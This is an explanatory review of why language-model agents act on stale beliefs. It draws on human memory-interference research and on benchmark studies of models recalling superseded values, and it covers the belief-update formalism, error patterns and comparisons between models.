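# Why language-model agents act on outdated beliefs: explanations drawn from human memory updating

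## What a stale belief is and where it can arise in an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task over many steps by using tools. It can search files, read web pages, run code or send messages. A task can take minutes or days, and in that time colleagues may edit files, prices may move, and the agent's own actions may change things too. An agent acts on a stale belief when it relies on something it read earlier that is no longer true.

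Suppose an agent is asked to invite twelve people to a meeting. It reads in the calendar that the meeting is in room 4. While it collects addresses and drafts the text, the organiser moves the meeting to room 7. The agent then sends all twelve invitations for room 4. We can't tell from the invitations alone why the agent got the room wrong. It may never have learned of the move, or it may have read about it a minute before sending them.

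### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, for instance to open a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a final reply. Between calls, the model often writes reasoning about what it has found and what to do next.

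A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information to use. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one so that the computer can reuse the work it has already done on the unchanged part. For the same reason, if the user switches to a different working folder halfway through, Codex leaves the earlier message about the old folder alone and, where possible, appends a new message about the new one, so both remain in the context. In the meeting example, the context would contain "room 4" from the calendar, "room 4" again in the agent's draft, and perhaps a line about room 7 further down. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe such a context as a mixture of evidence about past states and judgments the agent made along the way, which makes it hard to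 identify the facts that still hold.

A context has a maximum length, the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a version in which the model summarises its own history and drops redundant tool results. Compaction can remove an outdated value, but it can also preserve one if the summary keeps "meeting in room 4" and omits when the agent read it.

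Some agents also have a memory store, a set of notes or records outside the context window that the agent writes and later reads. The store survives compaction and can last across sessions, so an uncorrected note about room 4 can too. Many stores retrieve notes by their similarity in meaning to the current task. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this similarity doesn't show whether a note is still valid. If a user once mentioned cycling to work and later mentioned a broken leg, the store may still return the cycling note when the user asks for help with a commute.

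A language model draws on earlier text through attention. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that attention moves information in each layer from earlier tokens to later ones, and that the prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's list at the last layer. Any earlier information that matters for the prediction therefore has to reach that list. When the model is about to write the room number, each of its many attention units gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a blend of information in those proportions. The weights add up to one, so more weight on "room 4" leaves less for "room 7". The arithmetic contains no rule that the latest value is the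 valid one, so a model has to learn that in training.

### What makes a belief stale

A stale belief is a belief about the environment that was true when the agent formed it, became false after a later change, and still guides the agent's actions. Other errors can look similar from outside. If the agent misreads the calendar and thinks the meeting room is 14, its belief was never true. If it writes "room 12" when nothing it has read contains that number, it has invented a fact. If compaction has removed the room from its context and the agent leaves a blank or asks the organiser, it has forgotten. An agent whose context still contains the old "room 4" but which sends people to room 7 has no stale belief, because the old text isn't guiding its action.

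Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when scoring answers in *When Context Changes*. An answer can give the current value of the variable asked about, an old value of that variable, the value of another variable (here, the room of a different meeting) or something else. They call giving an old value "stale binding"; a plainer name is an old-value error.

Boutilier's *Generalized Update* (1995) separates beliefs that were mistaken from the start from beliefs that were correct until the world changed. Logicians call correcting a mistaken belief "revision" and keeping up with a changing world "update". Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the accepted rules for revision need drastic changes before they can describe update. An agent cannot always tell which of the two it needs. In Boutilier's example,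 a warehouse agent believes a forecast of snow and expects its trucks to be late, but a truck arrives on time. The truck may have sped through the snow, or it may never have snowed. Similarly, an agent that reopens the calendar and finds "room 7" may not know whether the meeting moved or it misread the entry earlier, although an experimenter who made the change would know.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses "stale belief" differently, for an expectation that an agent forms when it acts and keeps after the next observation contradicts it. Such an expectation may never have been true, so it can fall outside the definition above, although the failure to take in new evidence may well be the same.

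### In what sense an agent believes anything

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a model only predicts text and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it, and that tracking what is true could be a good way to predict text. They leave open whether any model does this in a way that counts as belief.

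An agent can have a stale belief even on an undemanding account of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Stalnaker, for whom believing something amounts to being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. An agent that sends invitations for room 4 acts in a way that would serve its task if the meeting were in room 4, and on this account it needs little more to count as believing that the meeting is there. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test a related idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three fields, including kidney disease screening, they gave each model 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the others. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. The unknowns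 in the test stayed fixed, so the result supports attributing beliefs to models but doesn't show how well models keep them up to date.

A model's "belief", then, can mean what its answers, its actions and probes of it reveal. Chao and colleagues test for beliefs in three ways, all of which apply easily to the meeting example. The first is to ask directly whether the meeting is still in room 4. The second is to make a request that assumes the old room, such as "Since we're in room 4, can you order a projector for it?", and see whether the agent objects. The third is to give the agent an ordinary task that doesn't mention a room but depends on the right one, such as sending the invitations.

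A probe tests what information a model holds. It can be a classifier, a small separate program that predicts a fact from the model's internal activity. Guo and colleagues train a classifier to recover the current value from a list of numbers recorded from this activity just before the model answers. They test the classifier on dialogues that were not used in training and compare it with one trained on shuffled labels. A probe can also be a direct question. Wang and colleagues add a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, measure the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and subtract the difference between those scores when the same question is asked with no history.

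Neither method reliably shows what a model believes. A classifier may find information that the model never uses, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like representation to guide the model's output as well as to be accurate, coherent and uniform across topics. A classifier's failure to find information is even weaker evidence, because the information could be in the model in some other form. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports such a failure and therefore limits its conclusion to the readouts tested. Asking the model directly changes the context and may prompt it to work out something it would not have worked out otherwise.

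### How an ideal agent would keep up

Researchers on planning have a standard description of an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot be sure which corridor it is in. The true state *s* is hidden. After each action *a* the agent receives an observation *o*, which depends on the state without fully revealing it. The agent keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every state the world might be in, and revises it at each step *t*:

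bₜ(s′) ∝ O(s′, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) · Σₛ T(s, aₜ₋₁, s′) · bₜ₋₁(s)

Here *T* is the probability that state *s* turns into state *s′* after the last action, *O* is the probability of the new observation if the state is now *s′*, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to one. The sum gives a prediction, based on the previous belief and the last action, of what may have changed since the last step, and *O* corrects that prediction using the new observation.

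The prediction matters even when no news comes. Suppose that a meeting has a 5 per cent chance of moving at each step and never moves back, and that the agent was certain the meeting was in room 4 when it read the calendar. After ten steps without news, an ideal agent would put the chance that the meeting is still there at about 60 per cent, and checking the calendar again would start to seem worthwhile. Kaelbling and colleagues treat looking as an action like any other, to be judged by the effort it takes and what the agent would learn.

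A typical language-model agent carries no such probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes it as a model that has to recover the present state from the raw text of a growing log at every call. The words "room 4" look the same in the log after ten steps as they did at the start. Two logs that would lead an ideal agent to the same belief can lead a model to different actions because the wording or the order differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder themselves mistakenly left the prediction step out of an earlier version of their algorithm. Omitting it gives wrong probabilities whenever the state can change between observations.

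### Four stages at which the agent can go wrong

The news of the move has to pass through several stages between the organiser's decision and the twelve invitations, and it can get lost at any of them.

The change may never reach the agent. The organiser edits the calendar, but no notification goes out and the agent does not open the calendar again. Its context mentions only room 4, so even the most careful reading would give room 4. *EnvOS* (2026), a framework for testing agents that operate computers, separates the change in the authoritative record from the channel through which an agent could observe it. Without that separation, a tester could blame a model's reasoning for missing a fact that the model never received.

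An agent can also receive new information and fail to work out what follows from it. Suppose an email from the building manager announces that rooms 4 and 7 are swapping all their bookings today. The email does not mention the meeting, so the agent has to combine it with what it read earlier to work out that the meeting is now in room 7. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation makes an earlier belief false but no sentence marks the belief as out of date. The two observations may concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other cases, a change in one thing makes a belief about another false, as with the broken leg and the cycling. Chao and colleagues consider these cases harder because nobody states the link.

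In other cases, the current value is available but the agent picks the old one. For example, the context contains the sentence "The meeting is now in room 7" among several mentions of room 4, and the agent writes room 4. It may give the same wrong answer to a direct question, even if a classifier can decode room 7 from its internal activity.

Finally, the agent may state the current value but still act on the old one. For example, it may answer "room 7" when asked where the meeting is, then send invitations from a draft that says room 4. This agent would pass a test made up only of questions. Stalnaker's standard gives the invitations more weight than the reply, and the definition of a stale belief also favors the invitations because it requires that the belief still guide action.

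The remedy depends on the stage at which updating fails. A reminder to reopen the calendar could help an agent that has no information about the room change, but it would help less if the new room is already in the agent's context.

### Four explanations

Research on human memory and reading suggests three explanations for such failures. The model may recall the old value instead of the new one because earlier, similar information disrupts memory for what came later, which psychologists call proactive interference. The model may not work out the new state before it acts, because replacing a value takes processing, as it does when people update an item in working memory. Or the agent may read about a change without revising its situation model, the picture of who and what is where that readers build from a text. The remaining explanation, which needs no theory of memory, is that the agent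 never checks again and assumes that what it read earlier is still true.

These explanations do not match the four stages one to one. Never looking again explains why a change does not reach the agent, and competition at recall is the likely explanation when the new room is in plain view and the agent writes the old one. The email about swapped bookings is harder to assign to one explanation, because a model that has not worked out the new room would send the same invitations as one that has not revised its understanding of the day. There is also more than one possible explanation for the agent that replies "room 7" and then invites people to room 4. The question may have made the new room prominent in a way that the draft did not, or the agent may have worked out the room only because somebody asked.

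## How old information disturbs human recall of new information

Psychologists have studied proactive interference, in which older memories disturb newer ones, since the 1890s. Altmann and Gray, in *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*, give the example of a driver who can't remember in the evening where they parked that morning, because memories of earlier parking places interfere. An agent that writes "room 4" after reading about room 7 may have the same problem. In retroactive interference, the newer memory disturbs the older one, so that today's parking place makes yesterday's harder to recall.

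MacLeod's *Interference theory* traces the first experiments on interference to John Bergström, who published them in 1893 and 1894. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles, each card showing one of ten words or pictures. They then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new positions. The second sort took much longer, and people often put cards where the matching pile used to be. When the second deck showed different words or pictures, the second sort took hardly any longer than the first, so tiredness wasn't the cause. The interference weakened as Bergström lengthened the break between sorts from three seconds to eight minutes.

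### Why the first list is easiest to remember

Proactive interference received much less attention than retroactive interference until Benton Underwood published *Interference and forgetting* in 1957. Underwood collected all the studies he could find that tested people's recall of a list 24 hours after they learned it and reported how many lists they had learned before. The more earlier lists people had learned, the less they recalled of the last one. Almost everyone in such experiments had learned several lists, so Underwood concluded that the usual estimates of how fast people forget were perhaps three times too high. The studies he compared may have differed in other ways, but Greenberg and Underwood had already reported the same decline in 1950.

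Interference also builds up within seconds. In 1959 Peterson and Peterson read people three consonants, made them count backwards so that they couldn't rehearse, and asked for the consonants after 3 to 18 seconds. Recall fell from almost perfect at the shortest delay to below 10 per cent at the longest. Keppel and Underwood (1962) then looked separately at the first three trials, which the Petersons had averaged with the rest. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) note that people forget little or nothing on the first trial, however long they wait. In one of Keppel and Underwood's experiments, recall at long delays settled at 99 per cent on the first trial and 58 per cent on the third. The delays were the same on both trials, so the passing of time can't explain the difference. Berman and colleagues add that counting backwards probably also causes some interference, because people have to remember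 the number they have reached.

Wickens, Born and Allen found in 1963 that recall improves when the material changes, as expected if similar items interfere with each other. They called this recovery "release from proactive interference". In the version of the experiment that became standard, people are given words from one category, such as fruits, for three trials. On the fourth trial, some get more fruits and others get animals, and those who get animals recall far more. Changes of meaning work well, but changing the length of the words usually makes little difference.

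Watkins and Watkins (1975) explained the build-up as cue overload. People recall the words using a cue such as "the fruits I just heard", and the cue becomes less effective for any one word as more words become attached to it. A new category provides a new cue. John Anderson found a related effect on speed. He taught people sentences that placed persons in locations, and they took longer to recognise a sentence if its person or location also appeared in others. In the meeting example, the cue is "the room for the meeting", and every move attaches another room to it.

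### One cue with two answers

In the AB-AC design, people first learn pairs of words such as "table–river" (A–B) and then pairs with the same first words and new second ones, such as "table–candle" (A–C). They show proactive interference if they recall "candle" less well than people who learned only the second list, and retroactive interference if they recall "river" less well than people who learned only the first list.

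Barnes and Underwood (1959) gave people the first word of each pair while they were learning the second list and asked for both answers. With practice, people produced more of the new answers and fewer of the old ones. But Briggs (1954) asked for whichever answer came to mind first, and found that first-list answers became more common again after people had finished learning the second list. In an experiment Underwood published in 1948, people recalled the second list better than the first after five hours, but recalled both equally well after two days. Comparisons from the 1940s also found that new lists disturbed memory for old ones more than old lists disturbed memory for new ones. The new answer therefore starts with an advantage that it loses over time, and people don't generally favour the old one.

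Old items also interfere when people only have to answer yes or no. In a task that Monsell used in 1978, people see a few letters, then a single letter, and decide whether it was in the set. They are slower to reject a letter from the previous trial's set than one they haven't seen recently, and they wrongly accept it more often. Jonides and Nee reviewed this "recent-negative" effect in 2006 as a case of proactive interference in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use. The evidence is less clear for longer lists, since Postman and Keppel (1977) found that interference built up only when people had to recall the words.

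### Keeping track of several changing values

In most of these tasks, the old answer stays correct for its own list. An agent's task is closer to the one in Yntema and Mueser's *Remembering the present states of a number of variables* (1960). Participants received a stream of messages, each pairing an object with a value, and between messages they answered questions about the current values. Schoppek's *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (2000) describes the two main conditions. Some people tracked many attributes of one object, which is like following the room, time, host and length of one meeting. Others tracked the same attribute for many objects, like the rooms of four meetings. The second group remembered less, and the usual explanation is that values of the same kind interfere with each other. Atkinson, Brelsford and Shiffrin's *Multiprocess Models for Memory with Applications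 to a Continuous Presentation Task* (1967) later tested mathematical models of memory with a similar task, in which a fixed set of cues kept getting new answers at random.

Yntema and Mueser's two conditions differed in both the number of objects and the similarity of the values. In 1997, Venturino tested these two factors separately with 100 participants, who tracked facts about fire engines. A new value arrived every seven seconds, and after five to seven new values, participants answered a question about a current one. They had to keep two, four or six values in mind. Whether the values belonged to the same attribute explained 15 per cent of the variation in performance, while the number of engines explained only 1 per cent. Having more values to remember hurt performance much more when they were all of the same kind.

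The task is hard because a person must recall the latest value for the engine in question, and can't do this by recalling whatever came last or by ignoring everything beyond a certain age. For example, if the tanker has four firefighters, the ladder truck gets seven, the tanker changes to five, and the pumper gets four, then the ladder truck's seven is older than the tanker's five, but both are current, while the tanker's four is out of date.

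When Venturino's participants got an answer wrong, they gave the previous value 44 per cent of the time. Each attribute had six possible values, so a random wrong guess would match the previous value only about a fifth of the time. They also gave these answers faster than other wrong ones, averaging 4.6 seconds rather than 5.3. This fits the idea that the old value came readily to mind and was recalled instead of the current one. It also fits the possibility that participants missed the latest update and confidently reported the last value they had taken in.

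Schoppek's own model of the experiment raises another doubt. In the model, each update leaves a separate memory trace, and the odds of retrieving a trace are 2*n*/√*L*, where *n* is the number of times the person has rehearsed it and *L* is its age in seconds. With twelve rehearsals, the best-fitting value, the chance of retrieval is about 90 per cent after 7 seconds and 74 per cent after 70. If the person is tracking *m* values of the same kind, Schoppek multiplies that chance by 1/*m* + 0.5, which is 1 for two values, 0.75 for four and 0.67 for six. The model has only two adjustable parameters and accounts for 89 per cent of the variation across Venturino's twelve conditions.

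This calculation counts only the current values of the other engines as competitors, not old values of the same engine. Much of the difficulty that Yntema and Mueser found could therefore come from mixing up one meeting's room with another's, an error that Guo and colleagues would score separately from an old-value error. But Schoppek points out that if people kept rehearsing outdated values, new ones could hardly compete with them.

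### Who resists interference, and how

In *Working-Memory Capacity, Proactive Interference, and Divided Attention*, Kane and Engle (2000) compared students who scored in the top and bottom quarters on a test of working memory capacity that required remembering words while solving sums. The 192 students in the first experiment studied three lists of ten words from one category, such as animals, and then a list from another. Before recalling each list, they counted aloud for 16 seconds. From the first list to the second and third, recall fell by a larger proportion among low scorers than among high scorers. When the category changed, recall rose by about two words in both groups.

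Throughout the experiment the students also tapped a sequence with their fingers. The sequence was easy for half of them and awkward enough to need attention for the others. The awkward sequence made the high scorers as vulnerable to interference as the low scorers, but hardly changed the low scorers' interference. Kane and Engle conclude that high scorers normally use attention to resist interference. In a second experiment, awkward tapping increased the high scorers' interference whether they did it while studying the words or while recalling them. High and low scorers also had very different college entrance test scores, so they may have differed in more than memory capacity. The effect of tapping within the high-scoring group doesn't depend on that comparison, because the experimenters assigned the sequences at random.

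Most of these students never gave a word from an earlier list by mistake, but they recalled fewer of the new words. Melton and Irwin (1940) saw a similar pattern with retroactive interference. As people practised a second list more, they recalled less of the first, yet they gave fewer wrong answers from the second. Interference may reduce recall without bringing the old answer to mind, or people may think of the old answer and hold it back. Rosen and Engle (1997) had people name animals for 10 to 15 minutes, and in one experiment told them to say every animal that occurred to them, including repeats. People with low capacity then named far more animals, and almost all of the extra ones were repeats.

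### Competition, or confusion about what is current

One account of interference is that old and new items compete during recall. The same cue brings up both, and the more strongly it brings up the old item, the less often the person recalls the new one. Another is that the person can remember both items but can't tell which is current. Underwood suggested in 1945 that people use time and context to keep lists apart, and that interference grows as these cues become less helpful.

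Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) showed that a hint at recall can be enough to reduce interference. People studied the names of outdoor games on three trials and indoor games on a fourth. Recall recovered on the fourth trial only if the experimenters pointed out the difference, but pointing it out after people had studied the words was enough. A hint given that late couldn't have changed how people took the words in, so it must have helped them find the right words or tell them apart from the earlier ones.

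Recall also depends on context. Bilodeau and Schlosberg (1951) had people learn two lists either in the same room or in two different ones, and those who changed rooms recalled the first list better than those who didn't. In a model by Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), a person's mental context changes constantly, and a cue works better the more the present context overlaps with the one in which the person learned the item. Soon after people learn the second list, their context is still close to the one in which they learned it. Later it overlaps no more with that context than with the first list's, which would explain how Underwood's second list lost its advantage over two days.

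Drifting context is probably not the whole explanation, because Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) report a result that is hard to explain unless the stored material itself interferes. MacLeod finds that most recent models of memory include both competition and context, and the disagreement is increasingly about how much each contributes. The answer would matter for an agent's design, because deleting repeated mentions of room 4 should help if old and new values compete, while a clear date beside each room might be enough if the difficulty is telling which value is current.

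### What interference predicts for agents

If interference affects an agent that has read both room numbers, its errors should mostly be the meeting's old room number rather than the rooms of other meetings. It should also give the old number more often than random guessing would. The human evidence for this prediction is mixed. Bergström's card sorters and Venturino's participants often gave old values, while Kane and Engle's students mostly left words out. But an agent that has to fill in a room number can't easily leave it out, so interference might cause wrong answers more often.

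Errors should also increase with the number of earlier values and with their similarity to the current one. The agent should make more errors about a meeting that has moved five times than about one that has moved once, even if the context is equally long and the latest room appears at the same point in it. Earlier rooms should cause more errors than the same amount of unrelated text. If a meeting has had only one room, the agent should report it correctly even after a lot of unrelated text, much as people remember the consonants on the first trial.

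Finally, errors should become rarer if someone removes the old values or makes them easy to tell apart from the current one. In an experiment by Muther (1965), people studied 20 items and learned that they could forget ten of them. They remembered the other ten considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, though not as well as people who had studied only ten. Deleting "room 4" from the agent's context should therefore help more than adding a note that it is out of date. People may come closer to deletion in working memory. *Interference control in working memory* (Rey-Mermet, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes removal as detaching an item from the context in which it occurred.

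Altmann and Gray argue that people cope with frequent change partly by letting each value fade, so that it is already weak when the next one arrives. In their experiments, people switched between two simple tasks, and after each instruction to switch they gradually became slower and made more errors, as if the instruction were fading. The comparison with agents is limited because text in an agent's context doesn't fade. Until compaction removes them, "room 4" and "room 7" both stay as legible as when the agent first read them. The human experiments can't show whether this makes interference worse or milder for a model, but they do suggest how to distinguish interference from a failure to look again. An agent that has never read about room 7 will send people to room 4 however few earlier rooms its context contains, and deleting room 4 from the context won't supply the new room.

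## Language models that answer with a superseded value

In 2025 Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun built PI-LLM, a test of proactive interference in language models. The model reads a stream of entries, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: moraine", that repeatedly update the values of up to 46 categories. It then has to give the latest value of each category. As in Yntema and Mueser's experiment with people, each new value replaces only the previous value of its own category.

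Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. When models got a category wrong, they mostly gave one of its old values. giantfish-fly's *PI-LLM Bench*, the dataset page for the test, reports that people score above 99 per cent on the task.

Wang and Sun also varied how many categories the model had to report while keeping the text the same length. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but it got fewer than 5 per cent right when it had to report all 46. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from answering many questions at once, which an agent that needs one room number doesn't have to do.

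Telling models to ignore the old values hardly helped. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction late in the stream to forget all earlier updates to a category, accuracy after 100 updates rose by less than ten percentage points, and wrong answers clustered on the values just before the instruction. Muther's participants, by contrast, remembered more when they learned that they could forget half the items. The models improved more with a fake exchange that made it look as if they had already answered one round of questions and were starting another. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45.

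### Thirty-nine models on the same task

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a larger version of the test in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They used 46 categories with several hundred real values each, and tested six levels, giving every category 3, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 300 values. At the highest level, the model reads 13,800 entries. They used the same sequences to test proactive interference, by asking for the latest value of every category, and retroactive interference, by asking for the first. Of the 54 models they tried, 39 completed all six levels.

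They summarised each model's results in an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

Here *N* is the number of values per category and *A*(*N*) is the percentage of correct answers. A model that is always right scores 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188.

On the latest values, average accuracy fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300. The average hides very large differences between models:

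| Model | Score for latest values | Score for first values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170.3 | 178.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 137.8 | 162.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 123.6 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 186.4 |
| o3 | 76.0 | 185.8 |
| o1 | 22.0 | 186.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 126.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached 91 per cent of the maximum, while o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, reached only 12 per cent. So whatever causes the decline isn't equally strong in every model of this general design.

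Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers about latest values from all 54 models. In 56.1 per cent of them the model gave an old value of the right category, and in 42.5 per cent it gave no value at all. It gave a value from another category in only 0.7 per cent and one that appeared nowhere in the text in 0.2 per cent. Of the answers that contained a value, about 97 per cent were old values of the right category. Interference predicts this pattern, which is cleaner than the one found in the human experiments. But the many answers without a value need another explanation, or at least an additional one.

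All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones, by 69.5 points on average. People usually show the reverse soon after learning. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early text because every later token can draw on it.

The layout of the task may also contribute. If the sequence opens with the 46 initial pairs, as the description suggests, a model can find all the first values by copying the top of the list. The latest values are scattered among shuffled updates, so finding them in the same text takes much more searching. In a long random sequence of 46 categories, one has to go back about 200 entries from the end, on average, to find the last mention of every category.

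Chattaraj and Raj also found that a model's size predicted its score on first values but not on latest ones, whereas Wang and Sun had found that larger models resisted proactive interference better. The newer result is weak evidence against an effect of size because companies often don't publish the size of their models, and Chattaraj and Raj used the same estimate of 2.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

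In another of their results, a model's answers within a session seemed to succeed or fail together. With 200 or more values per category, sessions tended to be either more than 85 per cent right or less than 5 per cent right. If each category's old and new values competed separately, a model that was right half the time would instead get around half of the 46 answers right in each session. Chattaraj and Raj think attention may settle on either early or recent text as a whole. The way a model goes through the list could have the same effect.

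### Old values or just more text

Models often do worse on longer texts, and adding updates makes a text longer. Guo and colleagues separated the effect of updates from the effect of length. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, prompts of 20, 40 or 80 lines in which one variable received several values and unrelated material filled the remaining lines. The model stayed nearly perfect on control prompts of the same length in which the variable received only one value.

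With two old values before the current one, the model's accuracy fell from 91 per cent at 20 lines to 70 per cent at 80 lines. With eight old values, it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Unrelated text therefore made interference worse, although it did no harm on its own. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable in question.

Larger models could handle more old values before they made errors. Guo and colleagues tested three of them on 50 prompts, each with 320 lines and 64 old values. GPT-4o made seven errors, giving an old value each time. Qwen2.5-72B gave an old value 11 times and Llama-3.1-70B 16 times. All three answered every control prompt of the same length correctly.

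A harder version, closer to an agent's work, has 36 scenarios about things such as meeting rooms, delivery routes and storage bins, each spread over 384 exchanges between a user and an assistant. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave the current value in 3 of the 36 scenarios and an old one in 31. When Guo and colleagues assigned the same old values to a different record, such as the rooms of another meeting, GPT-4o got all 36 right. This resembles the release from interference that Wickens and colleagues found when the material changed. It also fits Watkins and Watkins's idea of cue overload, since the old values caused errors only when they belonged to the record the question was about.

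Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, found the same error pattern when they tested three small open models on one variable at a time. They updated a person's mood, occupation, favourite colour or favourite animal up to 64 times. Of 2,009 wrong answers, 2,007 were old values. Qwen2.5-7B was still right 81 per cent of the time at 64 values, far better than in Guo and colleagues' test with eight old values. The number of updates a model can handle therefore depends heavily on the form of the task.

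They mainly studied quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so it can run on cheaper hardware. At four bits per parameter, Qwen's accuracy at 64 values fell from 81 to 68 per cent, but its accuracy over the whole test fell by only about one point. Someone who runs an agent on a compressed model could easily miss the larger drop.

In some tests that involve change, old values account for only a minority of the errors. Guo and colleagues also looked at two existing benchmarks in which people, objects or the contents of boxes change during a text. An earlier state of the right item accounted for 25.9 per cent of the errors in one and 1.4 per cent in the other. The share also depends on the answer format. On a benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70 per cent of the time whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. Old preferences made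 up 82 per cent of its errors when it wrote the answer and 29 per cent when it chose.

### Which old value comes back

The two main studies disagree about which old value a model gives. In Guo and colleagues' first test, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the most recent old value. With two old values, it gave the more recent one in all 54 of its old-value errors. The share fell to 81 per cent with four old values and 44 per cent with eight, where a random choice would give 12.5 per cent. It never gave the first value. The larger models also favoured recent values when there were 64, although they made few errors. GPT-4o made seven, and each time it gave one of the two most recent old values.

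Chattaraj and Raj found that when models answered with a superseded value, it tended to be an early one. They scored each of these errors by the value's position in its category's history, from beginning to end. With three values per category, the average position was 0.12. If the first value counts as 0 and the second as 0.5, about three quarters of these errors must have been the first value. As the number of values grew, the average moved towards the middle.

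The number of updates can't explain the disagreement, because three values per category means two old ones and a current one, and in that case Qwen's intrusions were always the more recent old value. The kind of model could explain some of it. Models were right 94 per cent of the time with three values, so the early intrusions come from a small number of errors, many of them made by weak models. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.0 overall, so it was almost always wrong even with three values, and it alone accounts for roughly two fifths of the errors at this level.

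The layout is another likely cause. A weak model that has to list 46 values might copy the 46 at the top. Guo and colleagues asked about one variable, so their models had no such list to copy. Shuffling the first values in among the later ones would test this. If copying is the cause, most of the early intrusions should disappear.

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also asked about one variable and found no strong preference for recent values, so copying a list can't be the whole explanation. The old values in their models' errors came from 13.8 positions back on average. Most of the errors came from Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, whose longest histories had 32 and 16 values respectively. A model choosing at random among 31 old values would go back 16 positions on average, and one choosing among 15 would go back 8. Their test used words, while Guo and colleagues used whole numbers and mostly different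 models. Either difference could have affected the results. In the PI-LLM results, errors began close to the latest value and spread towards the earliest as updates accumulated.

Models therefore seem unlikely to have a general preference for either early or recent old values. Repetition had a clearer effect. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, users changed their preferences for meals, music or ways of learning during a conversation. In half of the 1,200 dialogues, the user later said they were still thinking about an old choice. When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B then gave an old value, it was the repeated one at least 94 per cent of the time. Agents often repeat values in drafts, summaries and their own reasoning, so an agent may return to "room 4" because it has just written it in an invitation.

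Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because someone who is "still thinking about" a choice might be returning to it. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced that sentence in 600 dialogues with one stating that the old choice was no longer current. Qwen's accuracy rose from 12 to 62 per cent, the same as when they replaced the sentence with neutral text. However, Qwen still gave old values more often with the outdated label (25.5 per cent of answers) than with the neutral text (17 per cent). Both versions kept the original statement of the old choice, so the test doesn't show how much deleting every mention of it would help.

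Even with the label, the old value's position affected Qwen's answers. When Guo and colleagues moved the labelled mention closer to the question and changed nothing else, the share of Qwen's answers that gave old values rose from 15 to 37 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

### Are reasoning models worse at this?

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning models suit tasks that depend on early facts but may be a poor choice for following a changing situation. The six models they classed as reasoning models did very well on first values and badly on latest ones, and o1 came 35th of 39. Guo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered correctly in all 36 scenarios with 256 old values, where GPT-4o almost always failed.

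Newer models can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because GPT-5 appears in both. It had a perfect score in Guo and colleagues' study but barely half the maximum in Chattaraj and Raj's, where it was counted as a standard model. The number of questions is a more promising explanation. Guo and colleagues asked for one identifier, and a model that reasons can look for its last mention and check that nothing later changes it. With 46 categories, it has to repeat that search 46 times through a text of up to 13,800 entries. Llama 4 Maverick's sharp drop in performance between two categories and 46 shows how much the number of questions can matter.

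Both o1 and o4-mini scored exactly 22.0. If one computes the area by joining the measured points with straight lines, a model that is always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more gets the same score. Such a sudden drop would suggest a problem besides interference, which usually grows gradually. o1 could also still report first values perfectly from the longest texts.

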